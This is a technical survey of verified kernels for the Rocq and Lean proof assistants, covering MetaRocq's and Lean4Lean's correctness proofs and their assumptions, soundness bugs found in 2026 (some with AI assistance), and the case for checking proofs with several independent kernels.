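4. A finished program in a data type starts with one of that type's constructors, as every finished number starts with 0 or S. False has no constructors, so t′ cannot exist.

Rocq needs restrictions to keep its programs normalising. A function defined by f(n) = f(n) could have any return type, including False, and f(0) would then prove False. Rocq's guard condition therefore requires recursive calls to be on structurally smaller arguments. Types also have types, called universes, which form a hierarchy Type₀, Type₁, Type₂ and so on, each an element of the next. A universe that contained itself would also make every proposition provable.

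If Rocq proved that all its own programs normalise, it would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out. In the 1990s, Bruno Barras and Benjamin Werner avoided this limit in *Coq in Coq* by studying the Calculus of Constructions, the core of Coq without inductive data types or the hierarchy of universes. This calculus is weaker than Coq, so Coq can prove that it normalises. According to Sozeau, Barras later extended the work to a large fragment of Coq's theory that includes universes. The normalisation proof for that fragment gives consistency relative to a set theory with a number of inaccessible cardinals. In general, proving the consistency of a theory with n universes takes a theory with n + 1.

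Sozeau objects that this line of work concerns idealised calculi, which no theorem connects to the program that checks Rocq proofs.

### Writing down what Rocq accepts

MetaRocq grew out of Template-Coq, a plugin by Gregory Malecha that quotes Rocq programs, representing them as data inside Rocq. Its type `term` has a constructor for each construct of the language. For example, the function λx:nat. x becomes `tLambda` applied to the name x, the quotation of nat, and `tRel 0`, which refers to the variable bound by the nearest enclosing λ. OCaml code outside the logic does the quoting, much as ML code does for the reflection tool in HOL4.

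The typing rules define a relation on this data, written Σ; Γ ⊢ t : T, where Σ lists the definitions made so far and Γ the types of the variables. Each construct has one rule. For example, the rule for application says that if t has type Πx:A. B and u has type A, then t u has type B with u in place of x. One further rule can apply to any term. If t has type A, and A ≤ B for some type B, then t has type B. A ≤ B means that A and B evaluate to types that agree, except that a universe in A may be lower than its counterpart in B.

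*Coq Coq Correct!* (Sozeau, Boulier and colleagues, 2020) describes the aim as replacing a trusted code base with a "trusted theory base". A reader would trust the type theory's rules, about 1,000 lines in the 2025 version, instead of the kernel. The reference manual is partial and semi-formal, and Sozeau's team had to use the OCaml code to reconstruct the rules for data types that can move between universes.

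The specification uses definitions that are easy to read rather than fast to check. For example, Rocq represents universe levels as variables with constraints such as u < v, and MetaRocq defines a set of constraints as consistent if some assignment of numbers to the variables satisfies them all. The verified checker instead represents the constraints as a graph and looks for longest paths, and a proof relates this method to the definition. The developers can later substitute a faster algorithm without changing the rest.

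### The theorems about the rules

Step 3 of the consistency argument used subject reduction, the fact that evaluation preserves types. This is not obvious in dependent type theory. The proof must cover the basic evaluation step, which turns (λx:A. b) u into b with u in place of x.

1. The application is well typed, so the function has some type Πx:A′. B′ and u has type A′.
2. The function's own text gives it the type Πx:A. B, where B is the type of b. The general rule for ≤ must connect the two function types.
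3. Putting u in place of x is safe only if u has type A, so one needs A ≡ A′.

Injectivity of Π guarantees that A ≡ A′ whenever Πx:A. B ≤ Πx:A′. B′. Proving it requires reasoning about conversion as a whole, because conversion might in principle link two function types with non-convertible domains through a chain of unrelated programs.

MetaRocq uses confluence to show that two convertible function types evaluate to function types that agree part by part. Confluence means that if a program evaluates in two different ways, both results can be evaluated further to a common third. To prove confluence, the team defined a function ρ that carries out every evaluation step visible in a program at once. Whichever of those steps have already been taken, the remaining ones lead to ρ's result, so programs reached by different steps can both be evaluated to it. Local definitions complicate the proof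 because a step may replace a variable by its definition elsewhere in the program, which means ρ also has to evaluate the surrounding definitions.

Another theorem, principality, is that every well-typed program has a type that is ≤ all its other types. A checker can therefore infer this type and compare it with the stated one.

In 2020, the team had proved only confluence, and the verified checker relied on subject reduction and principality as conjectures. By 2021 the team had proved both. The proof of subject reduction does not cover pattern matching on coinductive types, which represent infinite data. Rocq itself violates subject reduction in that case, a known consequence of a design decision from the 1990s.

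### A checker that is right in both directions

The theorems about Milawa and Candle guarantee that whatever the prover accepts is derivable. *Correct and Complete Type Checking and Certified Erasure for Coq, in Coq* (Sozeau, Forster and colleagues, 2024) also proves the converse for its checker, so the checker rejects a program only if the rules do not allow it. The paper calls these properties soundness and completeness. Soundness here means that the checker faithfully implements the rules, not that the logic proves only truths.

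The central part of the checker is the conversion test, which takes two programs with proofs that both are well typed and returns either a proof that they are convertible or a proof that they are not. It evaluates each program just far enough to see its outermost construct. If both are function types, it compares their argument types and then their result types. If one is a function type and the other is nat, it reports that they are not convertible, which is justified by injectivity and the related theorems. If both apply the same defined function, it compares the arguments first and unfolds the definition only if that fails.

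While reformulating the typing rules for the completeness proof, the team found a mistake in how Rocq typed pattern matching. The kernel required two universe levels to be equal where one only had to be lower than the other, and it compared parameters that did not necessarily have the same type. As a result, a pattern match that the kernel accepted could evaluate to one that it rejected. Coq 8.14 corrected this by storing more information in each match.

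### The normalisation axiom

Rocq accepts a recursive function only with a justification that it finishes, so the team could not define the conversion test, let alone verify it, without an argument that evaluation ends. By Gödel's theorem, Rocq cannot supply this argument for its own theory. MetaRocq therefore assumes it:

For all Σ, Γ and t, if Σ and Γ are well formed and t is well typed in them, then no infinite sequence of evaluation steps starts from t.

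According to Tabareau and colleagues, the checker uses this axiom only to show that the conversion test terminates. The proof of confluence does not use it. The appeal to Gödel is slightly informal. In 2020, Sozeau and colleagues knew of no published version of Gödel's theorem for Rocq's exact calculus, but they expected it to hold because its proof works even in constructive arithmetic.

Candle's machine-code theorem needs no comparable assumption, since each rule of HOL does a finite amount of work on finite terms. Someone who doubts that HOL is consistent can still believe that Candle follows HOL's rules. For MetaRocq, the correctness of the checker is harder to separate from the consistency of the logic, because if some well-typed program ran forever, the axiom would be false and the theorem that rests on it would guarantee nothing.

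If MetaRocq's normalisation axiom were false, the damage would probably be limited. The axiom is used only to prove termination, and Rocq removes that proof when it turns the checker into executable code, so the most direct effect would be a checker that runs forever on some inputs. Any comparison that finished would still have followed steps that the rules allow. *What does it take to certify a conversion checker?* (Lennon-Bertrand, 2025) supports this reading with a smaller theory, where the correctness proof relies mostly on injectivity properties and needs normalisation mainly for termination. Lean4Lean, a Lean type checker partly verified in Lean, cannot use an axiom of this kind because Lean's type theory is known to lack normalisation.

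The axiom covers more than the theoretical strength of Rocq, however. MetaRocq assumes a function that accepts or rejects recursive definitions, rather than defining the guard condition itself. It also assumes a few properties of this function, for example that evaluation never turns an accepted definition into a rejected one. The 2020 version treats the test for data types in the same way. Assuming normalisation therefore means assuming that these tests reject every definition that would loop. In the real kernel the tests are ordinary code, and Sozeau reports that the guard check turned out to be incompatible with a newer axiom, univalence. MetaRocq thus includes part of the kernel's code in the "theory base" without examining it. In 2025, Tabareau, Sozeau and two others were writing the guard check in Rocq and working on a justification for it.

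There is good evidence for the properties that MetaRocq assumes without proof. Amin Timany and Sozeau proved on paper that a variant of Rocq's theory is consistent. *A sound pure type system with ranks as sorts and Type-in-Type* (2026) notes that such proofs assume an infinite sequence of inaccessible cardinals. This is a much stronger assumption than the single universe of sets that suffices for HOL. These proofs also do not show that programs terminate. Barras's work does, but for a slightly different calculus, and in 2021 linking it to MetaRocq's rules was still only planned.

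A checker for a weak enough theory can be verified without the normalisation axiom. *Martin-Löf à la Coq* (2024), by Adjedj and colleagues, describes a verified checker for a type theory with functions, pairs, numbers, equality and a single universe, and proves in Rocq that all programs of this theory normalise.

### From a Rocq function to a program

The verified checker is a Rocq function that contains many proofs, and running it directly would mean computing those proofs too. Rocq's extraction tool deletes proofs and types, a step called erasure, and outputs OCaml. MetaRocq verifies the erasure step.

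In the function that reverses a vector, erasure replaces the proof e that the two lengths are equal with a dummy value □. But coerce pattern-matches on this proof, and □ has no structure to match. Erasure can remove the match because an equality proof has only one possible form, eq_refl, and for eq_refl coerce returns its input unchanged. After some simplification, the call to coerce is gone and the program just reverses the list.

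The theorem about erasure is:

If t is a well-typed program without free variables and evaluates to v, then the erased version of t evaluates to an erased version of v.

Numbers contain nothing to erase, so a program that returns a number gives the same result before and after erasure. The theorem applies to programs that have a value, and showing that every program of type nat has one again requires normalisation.

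Extraction also caused a practical problem, because OCaml's type checker rejected the first extracted version of the checker and the team had to rewrite parts of the Rocq source. The team has since verified a route that avoids OCaml's type checker by compiling to Malfunction, an untyped language that the OCaml compiler can process. The proof covers about ten compiler passes. It also shows that functions compiled from Rocq do not modify stored data, which allows other code to call them. After Malfunction, the result depends on OCaml's compiler and runtime and on an interface file that lists the types of the compiled functions. Another project, CertiCoq, compiles erased programs to C, from which the verified compiler CompCert can produce assembly code.

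The result is a separate program that a user can run on a definition with the command `MetaRocq Check`. Rocq's own OCaml kernel remains unverified, and it checked MetaRocq's proofs, so a bug in it could in principle also affect the proof that its replacement is correct. Milawa, by contrast, was checked in a different prover, HOL4.

### What the verified checker leaves out

The table draws on Sozeau's list of limitations from 2021, the 2024 journal paper and the 2025 talk.

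| Feature of Rocq's kernel | What it does | In MetaRocq |
|---|---|---|
| Modules | group definitions and let one group take another as a parameter | left out in 2024 |
| Guard condition | excludes recursive definitions that would break normalisation | assumed; verified version in progress in 2025 |
| η-conversion | makes f convertible with λx. f x | left out in 2024; theory in progress in 2025 |
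| Template polymorphism | lets older data types work at several universe levels | left out in 2024 |
| SProp | a universe in which any two proofs of a proposition are convertible | present in the syntax but not the rules in 2021; theory in progress in 2025 |
| Machine integers and floating-point numbers | allow fast arithmetic | present in the syntax but not the rules in 2021 |
| Virtual machine and compilation to native code | speed up the conversion test | left out in 2021 |

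In 2021, the checker could not handle most of Rocq's standard library because it lacked η-conversion and template polymorphism. It could check the first part of a library for homotopy type theory, including one large proof, but Sozeau gives no running times. Its algorithms are simpler than the kernel's. It uses a naive method for universes and, according to *A Lazy, Concurrent Convertibility Checker* (2025), a fixed strategy for unfolding definitions.

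The project has grown from 50,000 lines in 2020 to about 250,000 in 2025. The theorems about the rules account for 150,000 of these, the checker for 20,000 and erasure for 45,000. Another 6,000 lines contain a formalisation of Löb's theorem.

η-conversion has held the project up longest. In 2021, Sozeau thought the team had found a solution. The difficulty shows in a program such as λx:A. (λy:B. y) x. Applying the inner function gives λx:A. x, while η gives λy:B. y, and these two have no common result unless A and B do. In a well-typed program A and B are convertible, but MetaRocq defines conversion for all programs, typed or not, before it defines typing. Confluence fails, and the proof of injectivity fails with it.

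The usual alternative is to define conversion only for typed programs and derive injectivity from a normalisation proof. Such a proof needs a theory stronger than the one under study, so Gödel's theorem also rules out this approach for work on Rocq inside Rocq.

Carneiro, Coquand and colleagues (2026), in *Definitional Inversion, Without Normalisation*, prove injectivity by describing a type through finite observations, such as "this type evaluates to a function type". Each observation gives partial information about the type's elements, and the proof combines this information. The normalisation method instead describes a type by its final form, which a type that evaluates forever does not have. Ordinary induction on numbers is enough for the new proof. The method works with η, and even in a theory whose universe contains itself, where normalisation fails. They call MetaRocq's reliance on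 confluence and untyped conversion a big blocker to checking large libraries.

They formalised the proof in Agda, Lean and Rocq with help from the AI system Claude, which wrote the whole Agda version under close human guidance. The Rocq version is a candidate for inclusion in MetaRocq, but it covers only functions, one universe, and the constructors 0 and S for numbers. They call extending it to Rocq's data types "a significant challenge".

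## Lean4Lean: a Lean type checker partly verified in Lean

Mario Carneiro first wrote Lean4Lean, a complete external type checker for Lean 4, in Lean. It can check all of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. He is now proving the checker correct, whereas the MetaRocq team wrote its checker together with the proofs and left some of the kernel's features for later. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2026) reports proofs about the checker's central functions that still depend on conjectures about Lean's logic.

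Lean 4's history prompted the project. According to Carneiro, nobody reported a soundness bug in Lean 3's C++ kernel during its release history. For Lean 4, the developers rewrote almost everything else in Lean itself. They kept the C++ kernel but added fast arithmetic on large numbers, more general data types and direct access to the fields of a record. These additions introduced some soundness bugs. The rewrite also made the existing external checkers useless. Carneiro concludes that starting afresh and trying harder does not prevent such mistakes, and that a prover needs testing, independent reimplementation and formal verification.

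### A model of Lean in set theory

Lean's type theory is close to Rocq's, but in Lean any two proofs of the same proposition are convertible (Lean users say "definitionally equal"), a rule called proof irrelevance. Lean also has no guard condition. Instead, its kernel generates a function called a recursor for each data type, and all recursion in checked terms goes through recursors. Lean has three axioms: propositions that imply each other are equal, one can form quotients of types, and one can choose an element from any non-empty type.

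In his 2019 master's thesis, Carneiro gave a model of this theory in the set theory ZFC. Carneiro (2024), in a talk also called *Lean4Lean*, summarises it:

- The universe of propositions has two members, the empty set for false propositions and the one-element set {•} for true ones.
- Every proof denotes the same object •, as proof irrelevance requires.
- A function type denotes a set of functions.
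- Each universe above the propositions denotes the collection of all sets built up before a certain inaccessible cardinal. A universe has to contain every function type and data type formed from its members, which is why it must be so large.

The soundness theorem for this model is:

If Γ ⊢ e : α, then there is a number k such that, if k inaccessible cardinals exist, the value of e is a member of the value of α.

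Consistency follows, because if some program without free variables had type False, its value would be a member of the empty set for some k, and ZFC with k inaccessible cardinals would be contradictory. The number k depends on the proof, since some proofs mention more universes than others. Lean as a whole therefore needs the axiom "there are at least n inaccessible cardinals" for every n. Conversely, Lean can build a model of ZFC with n inaccessible cardinals for each n, so Lean is consistent if and only if ZFC with all these axioms is consistent.

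For any fixed k, Lean should be able to use higher universes to prove that the part of itself that needs at most k inaccessible cardinals is consistent. It cannot prove this for all k at once. Every Lean proof belongs to one of these parts, so such a theorem would imply that Lean is consistent, which Lean cannot prove by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Lean can still prove that it is consistent if enough inaccessible cardinals exist, much as HOL4 proves inner HOL consistent by assuming a universe of sets. Carneiro plans to formalise this statement. According to Carneiro's keynote *Lean4Lean* (2026), the soundness proof had not been formalised as of January 2026.

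The paper proof also predates Lean 4, and it no longer applies directly because two of Lean 4's new features affect the theory. One is nested data types, such as a tree whose nodes contain lists of trees. The other is η for structures, which makes a record convertible with the record rebuilt from its own fields. Sebastian Ullrich's doctoral thesis covers some of the changes.

### The checker as a program

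Lean4Lean follows the C++ kernel closely, with the same shortcuts in the same order. Carneiro measured both on one processor core:

| Library | C++ kernel | Lean4Lean | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean's own code | 37.0 s | 44.6 s | 1.21 |
| Batteries, an extended standard library | 32.5 s | 45.7 s | 1.40 |
| Mathlib, including both of these | 44.5 min | 58.8 min | 1.32 |

He puts the slowdown at 20 to 50 per cent overall, and attributes it mainly to Lean's compiler and the way Lean represents data. More recent figures come from Lean Kernel Arena, a website that runs Lean checkers on a common set of tests. In late November 2026, Lean4Lean took 40.3 minutes to check Mathlib and the official kernel took 33.7. A newer checker written in Lean, con-leche, took 17.0, so the language itself doesn't seem to be what limits speed.

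Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* shows that Lean4Lean rejected all 97 invalid proofs in the arena's correctness tests and accepted 143 of the 150 valid ones. The seven wrong rejections do not threaten soundness, but they mean that the checker cannot handle every Lean project. The page does not explain them. A fixed recursion limit, which Lean4Lean needs for reasons given below, may have caused some of them, since Lean4Lean gave up within about a second on six of the seven, including one that the official kernel took 23.5 seconds to accept.

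Lean4Lean deliberately differs from the C++ kernel in a few places. Both use fast built-in arithmetic for functions such as addition, but Lean4Lean first checks that the library's definition of addition satisfies a + 0 ≡ a and a + S n ≡ S (a + n), so that the built-in result must agree with it. The C++ kernel omits this check, but exploiting the omission would require replacing Lean's basic library, which Lean does not support. Lean4Lean also refuses `reduceBool`, which lets the C++ kernel accept the result of running compiled code. That code can call arbitrary C functions. Carneiro calls the feature unsound by design, and Mathlib avoids it.

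Lean4Lean copies the official C++ kernel so closely that, according to the project's README in Reservoir's *Lean-for-Lean*, it is not really an independent implementation and probably shares some of the kernel's bugs. One soundness bug found in 2026 was in both. The copying also makes verification more useful, because a mistake that Carneiro finds while proving Lean4Lean correct is likely to be in the official kernel too.

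### One relation for typing and equality

For the proofs, Carneiro wrote down Lean's rules as a relation

Γ ⊢ e ≡ e′ : α,

which means that e and e′ are equal terms of type α when the variables have the types listed in Γ. He defines Γ ⊢ e : α, "e has type α", as Γ ⊢ e ≡ e : α.

Carneiro's thesis used two relations that refer to each other. Typing depends on equality, because a term of type α also has every type equal to α. Equality depends on typing, because two terms are equal by proof irrelevance only if they have the same proposition as their type. Merging the relations makes proofs by induction easier and avoids Lean's poor support for relations defined in terms of each other. Carneiro conjectures that the two formulations agree.

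The table gives the status of the main properties. The first six rows are based on the published paper, and the last two on Carneiro's 2024 talk.

| Property | Meaning | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Weakening | extra variables in Γ do no harm | proved |
| Substitution | a term can replace a variable of the same type | proved |
| Types are well typed | if e has type α, then α is itself a type | proved |
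| Unique typing | if e has types α and β, then α ≡ β | conjecture |
| Definitional inversion | equal function types have equal parts, equal universes have equal levels, and no universe equals a function type | conjecture |
| Strengthening | variables that two terms do not mention do not affect whether they are equal | conjecture |
| Transitivity of the kernel's equality test | if the kernel accepts a = b and b = c, it accepts a = c | false |
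| Subject reduction for the kernel's type test | if the kernel accepts a term, it accepts what the term evaluates to | false |

The thesis stated unique typing and definitional inversion as theorems, but Carneiro found a gap in the proof when he formalised it. The proof used induction on the number of times a derivation switches between typing and equality. Suppose a term whose typing needs j switches is substituted for a variable in a judgement with i switches. The proof required the result to need at most max(i, j) switches, but it may need i + j, because the term's derivation can end up inside the judgement's derivation. The induction hypothesis does not cover that many switches.

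Carneiro still believes both statements. Consistency does not depend on them, because the thesis also describes a way to build the model without unique typing, but the checker's correctness does. For example, Lean4Lean keeps groups of terms it has found equal. If it has found a ≡ b at one type and b ≡ c at another, it treats a and c as equal, which unique typing justifies.

MetaRocq's proof of the corresponding property does not work for Lean. MetaRocq defines conversion without mentioning types, which is impossible for Lean because of proof irrelevance. MetaRocq's confluence theorem, as stated, is also false for Lean, since two different proofs of one proposition are definitionally equal but may not evaluate to a common result. In 2024, Carneiro was trying to prove a weaker form in which the two results may differ in the proofs they contain and by η, but had not proved the main step. The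 2026 injectivity proof by Carneiro, Coquand and colleagues may help, though it covers a much smaller theory than Lean's.

### Why the kernel's equality test is not transitive

The relation ≡ is the one that the rules define. No program can decide it. Carneiro's argument uses a proposition acc(n), which means that every climb from n through larger and larger numbers comes to an end. This is false for every n, but a user can assume it, and then h, a variable of type acc(0), stands for its proof. Lean allows recursion on such proofs. Let M be a Turing machine and define

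f(n, h) = f(n + 1, h′) if M runs for at least n steps, and otherwise 0,

where h′ is the proof of acc(n + 1) that follows from h.

1. A recursor can evaluate only when the proof starts with a constructor. In f(0, h), the proof h is just a variable, so evaluation is stuck.
2. From h one can construct another proof h* of acc(0) that does start with the constructor. By proof irrelevance, h ≡ h*.
3. Hence f(0, h) ≡ f(0, h*), which evaluates to f(1, h′).
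4. The same argument applies to f(1, h′), and so on. If M ever stops, the rules give f(0, h) ≡ 0, and if it runs forever they do not.

A program that decided ≡ would therefore solve the halting problem. (The slides state the condition in step 4 the wrong way round, but the definition of f gives 0 only if M stops.)

Lean's kernel tests a narrower relation instead. It accepts f(0, h) = f(0, h*), because the two sides differ only in a proof, and f(0, h*) = f(1, h′), because the left side evaluates to the right. It rejects f(0, h) = f(1, h′), because it can't evaluate either side and the numbers 0 and 1 differ. Carneiro describes such failures as extremely rare in practice, and users can get around them by inserting identity functions that make the kernel go through the middle term.

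Three of the arena's tests appear, from their names, to contain an example of this kind. Both the official kernel and Lean4Lean accept the two halves and reject the combination. In another pair of tests, named after subject reduction, both checkers accept one term and reject the other. The arena sets no expected answer for these tests because they have no known effect on soundness.

A correctness theorem for Lean4Lean can therefore show only that whatever the checker accepts follows from the rules. It cannot also show that the checker rejects only what the rules do not allow, as MetaRocq's completeness theorem does for its checker.

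### What Carneiro has proved about the code

Because Lean lacks normalisation, Carneiro cannot assume, as MetaRocq does, that the checker always finishes. Instead, the checker stops with an error after 1,000 nested calls of certain functions, a limit high enough for all of Mathlib. The limit makes termination obvious and does not affect soundness, because the theorems concern only runs that return an answer.

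The checker is a large group of functions that call one another, and Carneiro found that the calls form cycles only through four of them:

- `isDefEqCore` compares two terms. If it returns true, the terms are equal according to the rules.
- `whnf` evaluates a term until its outermost construct is visible. The result is equal to the original term.
- `whnfCore` does the same without unfolding definitions, and has the same specification.
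- `inferType` returns a type for a term. The term has this type according to the rules. A faster mode assumes that the term is well typed and only works out the type.

He assumes that the four functions meet these specifications under a given limit on nested calls, proves that they still do when the limit is raised by one, and concludes by induction that they always do.

The specifications also have to connect kernel terms, which have twelve constructors, to terms in the formal theory, which have six, so Carneiro defined a relation between the two. This relation translates a local definition to its value and a number such as 5 to five applications of the successor function to 0. Direct access to a record's field is hardest to translate, because the right translation depends on the record's type. One kernel term can have several translations, but they are all equal under the theory's rules.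 The specification of `whnf` can therefore require only that the result and the original term share a translation.

The preprint of *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) reported only some initial steps. By the published version, Carneiro had verified the main body of the checker in this way, apart from data types and access to record fields. A new method for comparing universe levels also remained unverified, as did the function that adds a definition or theorem to the environment, the kernel's list of everything accepted so far. Carneiro considers this last gap the most significant, since nobody can use the kernel without that function. If the conjectures hold, the existing theorems show that Lean4Lean works as a type checker for a fixed environment.

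### A bug found by a failed proof

One step of the verification exposed a soundness bug in Lean's own code. When Lean4Lean infers the type of a function, it simplifies terms of the form (λx. c) e to c if x does not occur in c. Carneiro had to prove that this never changes a term's meaning, which requires the test for whether x occurs in c to be correct.

1. Lean does not search c for variables. Each term carries a 64-bit record about itself, and 20 of the bits give the range of variables in it that no λ inside the term binds.
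2. A very large term can have a range that does not fit into 20 bits. The code that computes the record checked for this and called `panic!`. In Lean, that function prints an error message and then continues with a default value, here 0.
3. A record of 0 describes a term without any variables, which is the worst possible default because it switches on every shortcut.
4. Expressions for universe levels have a similar record. Let g(ℓ) = max(0, ℓ), which always equals ℓ. Applying g to a level variable u 2²⁴ times gives an expression equal to u, but nested so deeply that its record overflows. Lean then treats it as an expression without variables.
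5. From this one can derive that the expressions for any two levels u and v are equal, and hence that the universe of propositions equals the universe of ordinary types.

The last equation gives a contradiction because it turns the type of natural numbers into a proposition with 0 and 1 as proofs, and proof irrelevance then makes 0 and 1 equal. Carneiro found the bug without testing, by failing to prove a theorem and working backwards to an exploit. The verification of Milawa had revealed no bug this serious.

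Lean's developers fixed the bug by moving the panic into C++ code, where it crashes the program, and by hiding from Lean's logic the function that computes the record. But because the range comes from 20 bits, Lean can still prove that it is below 2²⁰ for every term, including terms too large ever to occur in a running program. Carneiro's proof needs the range to be correct for all terms, so he assumes this as an axiom, which he acknowledges is unsound. Since the axiom contradicts the rest of Lean, it could be used to prove anything. Until he replaces it, Lean's acceptance of the correctness proof is convincing only to readers who trust that the proof uses the axiom as intended.

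### What a finished result would say

Jason Rute asked Carneiro in October 2023 what "soundness" would mean for such a checker. In the exchange, which the Zulip Chat Archive (2023) preserves, he suggested that every theorem the kernel accepts, using Lean's standard axioms, would be true in ZFC with infinitely many large cardinals. Carneiro had pointed to his thesis as the intended model. Put together from the parts he has planned, the finished theorem would be roughly this:

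Lean4Lean never accepts a proof of False if there are at least n inaccessible cardinals for every natural number n and the user adds no axioms beyond Lean's three.

Its proof has two parts. The first must show that every declaration Lean4Lean accepts follows from the rules. This still requires proofs about the environment, proofs of the typing conjectures, and a replacement for the unsound axiom. The second must show that every statement provable from the rules is true in the model. A proof of this exists on paper for an older version of Lean.

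Neither half has an account of data types. Lean4Lean fully implements them, but the formal theory does not yet specify which equations a new data type may add. The theory currently has one general rule that admits equations listed in the environment, and each theorem about the rules makes its own assumptions about that list. Carneiro calls this the largest remaining piece of work on the theory.

Even the complete theorem would be about functions in Lean's logic, so users would still have to trust the compiler that turns them into a program. Candle's theorem, by contrast, covers machine code. Lean's official kernel, written in C++, would also remain unverified unless Lean4Lean replaced it. Carneiro's long-term aim is a fully verified kernel written in Lean.

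## Soundness bugs in Rocq and Lean, and checking with several independent kernels

Neither MetaRocq nor Lean4Lean has replaced the kernel it models, so Rocq and Lean users still rely on unverified OCaml and C++ code. The known bugs in that code are the most direct evidence of how much a verified kernel would help. Much of this evidence dates from 2026, when people began using AI systems to search for such bugs.

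### One bug a year in Rocq, and a search with Claude

*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) reports an average of one critical bug a year in Rocq, the same rate Sozeau gives. Several of these bugs were in the guard check on recursive functions, and several more were in Rocq's two fast evaluators, a virtual machine and a compiler to native code. CompCert's proofs call the virtual machine directly in a few places and never call the native compiler directly, but some tactics may call either one automatically, so a project can depend on these evaluators without its authors choosing to.

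MetaRocq would not yet have prevented bugs in the guard check, which it assumes works, or in the two evaluators, which it did not cover as of 2021.

The rate of reported bugs also depends on how hard people look for them. In March 2026, Stérin had Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model from Anthropic, look for proofs of False with tips from experts. Claude found seven ways to prove False in Rocq and none in Lean's official kernel. It also found two in nanoda, an independent Lean checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, and one in Lean4Lean. The difference between Rocq and Lean's official kernel is not clear evidence in Lean's favour, because the tips for Rocq were more precise, and within five months other people using AI systems had found several ways to prove False in Lean's official kernel.

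### The Lean bugs of July and August 2026

Most of these bugs involve metaprograms, which are programs, such as tactics, that Lean runs while it processes a file. A metaprogram can send a definition straight to the kernel, bypassing the checks that Lean's front end makes on ordinary source text. When a proof's author may be dishonest, Lean's developers recommend a tool called comparator, which checks an exported copy of the proof. The worst bugs are therefore the ones that can still be exploited after export.

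The first did not. Patrick Hulin found it with the help of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, and the developers fixed it in Lean 4.32.1, released on 22 July 2026. The kernel had failed to reject certain definitions that contained stray variables. According to the release notes, only a malicious metaprogram running in the same process as the kernel could exploit this, and such a program already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted.

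Three days later, Ramana Kumar, who had built the HOL4 reflection tool with Fallenstein, published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number N by 3N + 1 always leads to 1. Kumar had produced the proof with AI assistance, and Lean's kernel accepted it. Lean's creator recounts in de Moura (2026), *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, that Kiran Gopinathan reduced the proof to a short proof of False on 28 July, and that a fix was ready an hour after his report.

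The fault was in the code for nested data types. The kernel translates a nested type into an auxiliary one and drops any parameters that no constructor uses. It had never checked that these parameters were well typed. According to the notes for Lean 4.32.2 (2026), this bug works even against comparator. Brossard's (2026) security advisory, *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, lists every Lean 4 version up to 4.31.0 as affected, so the fault was already in the official kernel when Claude found nothing there in March.

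Lean 4.33.0 (2026), released on 10 August, contains twelve changes related to the kernel. Its release notes label four of them as fixes for soundness bugs, a fifth as a fix for a soundness issue in the module system, and a sixth as a possible soundness issue. Only two of the six affect users of comparator. One is the Collatz bug, and the other is the kernel's failure to recognise some universe level expressions that can denote the universe of propositions.

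Later that month, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported three more routes to False, which he had found with the company's internal models. The notes for Lean 4.33.1 (2026) and Lean 4.34.0 (2026) describe them:

- *The equality cache.* The kernel kept groups of terms that it had found equal. Its equality test is not transitive, so the grouping could make the answer to one question depend on which questions had come before. A specially built data type could exploit this to get a recursor whose type did not match its computation rule.
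- *The test for propositions.* Before letting a proof read data out of a record, the kernel must ask whether the record's type is a proposition. When it could not tell, it answered "no" where it should have rejected the term.
- *Reference counting.* Lean's runtime counts the references to each object to know when it can reuse the memory. The 32-bit counter could overflow on a machine with enough free memory, and the resulting corruption could lead the official kernel to accept a proof of False.

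All three need a deliberately constructed input. They matter to someone who checks proofs from strangers but, according to the notes, pose no danger to a team that only checks its own code.

The same two releases address a bug in GMP, the library Lean uses for arithmetic on large numbers. Versions before 6.3.0 can give wrong results in rare cases, and the official portable Linux releases of Lean had included version 6.1.2. Lean can no longer be built with an older GMP. Its kernel also now limits the numbers it computes to 128 megabytes each, partly to keep GMP to sizes at which it has been widely used.

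Another false proof relied on compiled code rather than a flaw in the kernel's rules. The security company Trail of Bits found, with the help of GPT-5.6, that the compiled version of one of Lean's string functions disagreed with its definition in the logic. The company's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* uses the resulting contradiction to prove Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. This works only with `native_decide`, a tactic that accepts the results of compiled code as proof. Lean adds an axiom to any theorem proved this way, so a reader who lists the theorem's axioms will see that it also relies on the compiler.

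### Several kernels instead of one verified kernel

Lean's developers put most of their effort into a different protection, getting people to write more kernels and comparing the results. According to slides from June (Lean, 2026), disagreement between independent kernels exposes bugs that neither would catch alone. Carneiro had already had success with this approach. While rewriting the checker of the set-theoretic prover Mizar in Rust, he found four ways to prove False in the original (*Reimplementing Mizar in Rust*, 2023). He notes that Mizar was a good place to look for bugs because a small team maintained a large program whose source code was not public.

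The Lean bugs were a harder test, and checking with several kernels only partly worked. Kumar's false proof also passed nanoda, which checked the parameters that the official kernel skipped but accepted an ill-typed term there because of an unrelated bug. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and it was fixed a week before the official kernel's bug came to light, but Kumar had used a copy from just before the fix. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, though he cannot rule out that the model had seen Chen's report.

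The fault in the test for propositions was worse for the strategy of checking with several kernels, because nanoda had it too and accepted the same false proof. There is no sign that the fault was copied from one program to the other. People writing separate programs can misread the same rule or overlook the same rare case.

Lean4Lean shared the nested-type fault because Carneiro had ported that part of the official kernel. In the Collatz case, Lean4Lean rejected nothing that nanoda had missed. The release notes state only that its developers' colleagues "believe" it lacks the proposition fault.

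De Moura replied that checking with an independent kernel still works. He argues that the false proof needed two distinct bugs in two programs, and that users should keep both programs up to date. Brossard concluded instead that independent rechecking had not been sufficient. Both are right about the episode, but they disagree about what users can expect from a second checker.

Suppose an attacker has a 1 in 10 chance of finding a usable bug in the official kernel, and the same chance for nanoda. If the two chances are independent, the attacker gets past both at most 1 time in 100, and less often if it is hard to exploit both bugs in a single proof. An honest mistake is much less likely to get through, because it would have to trigger both bugs by accident. The attacker's chance rises back towards 1 in 10 if the chances are not independent, either because the two programs share a fault or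 because a strong AI system can search every kernel with the same skill.

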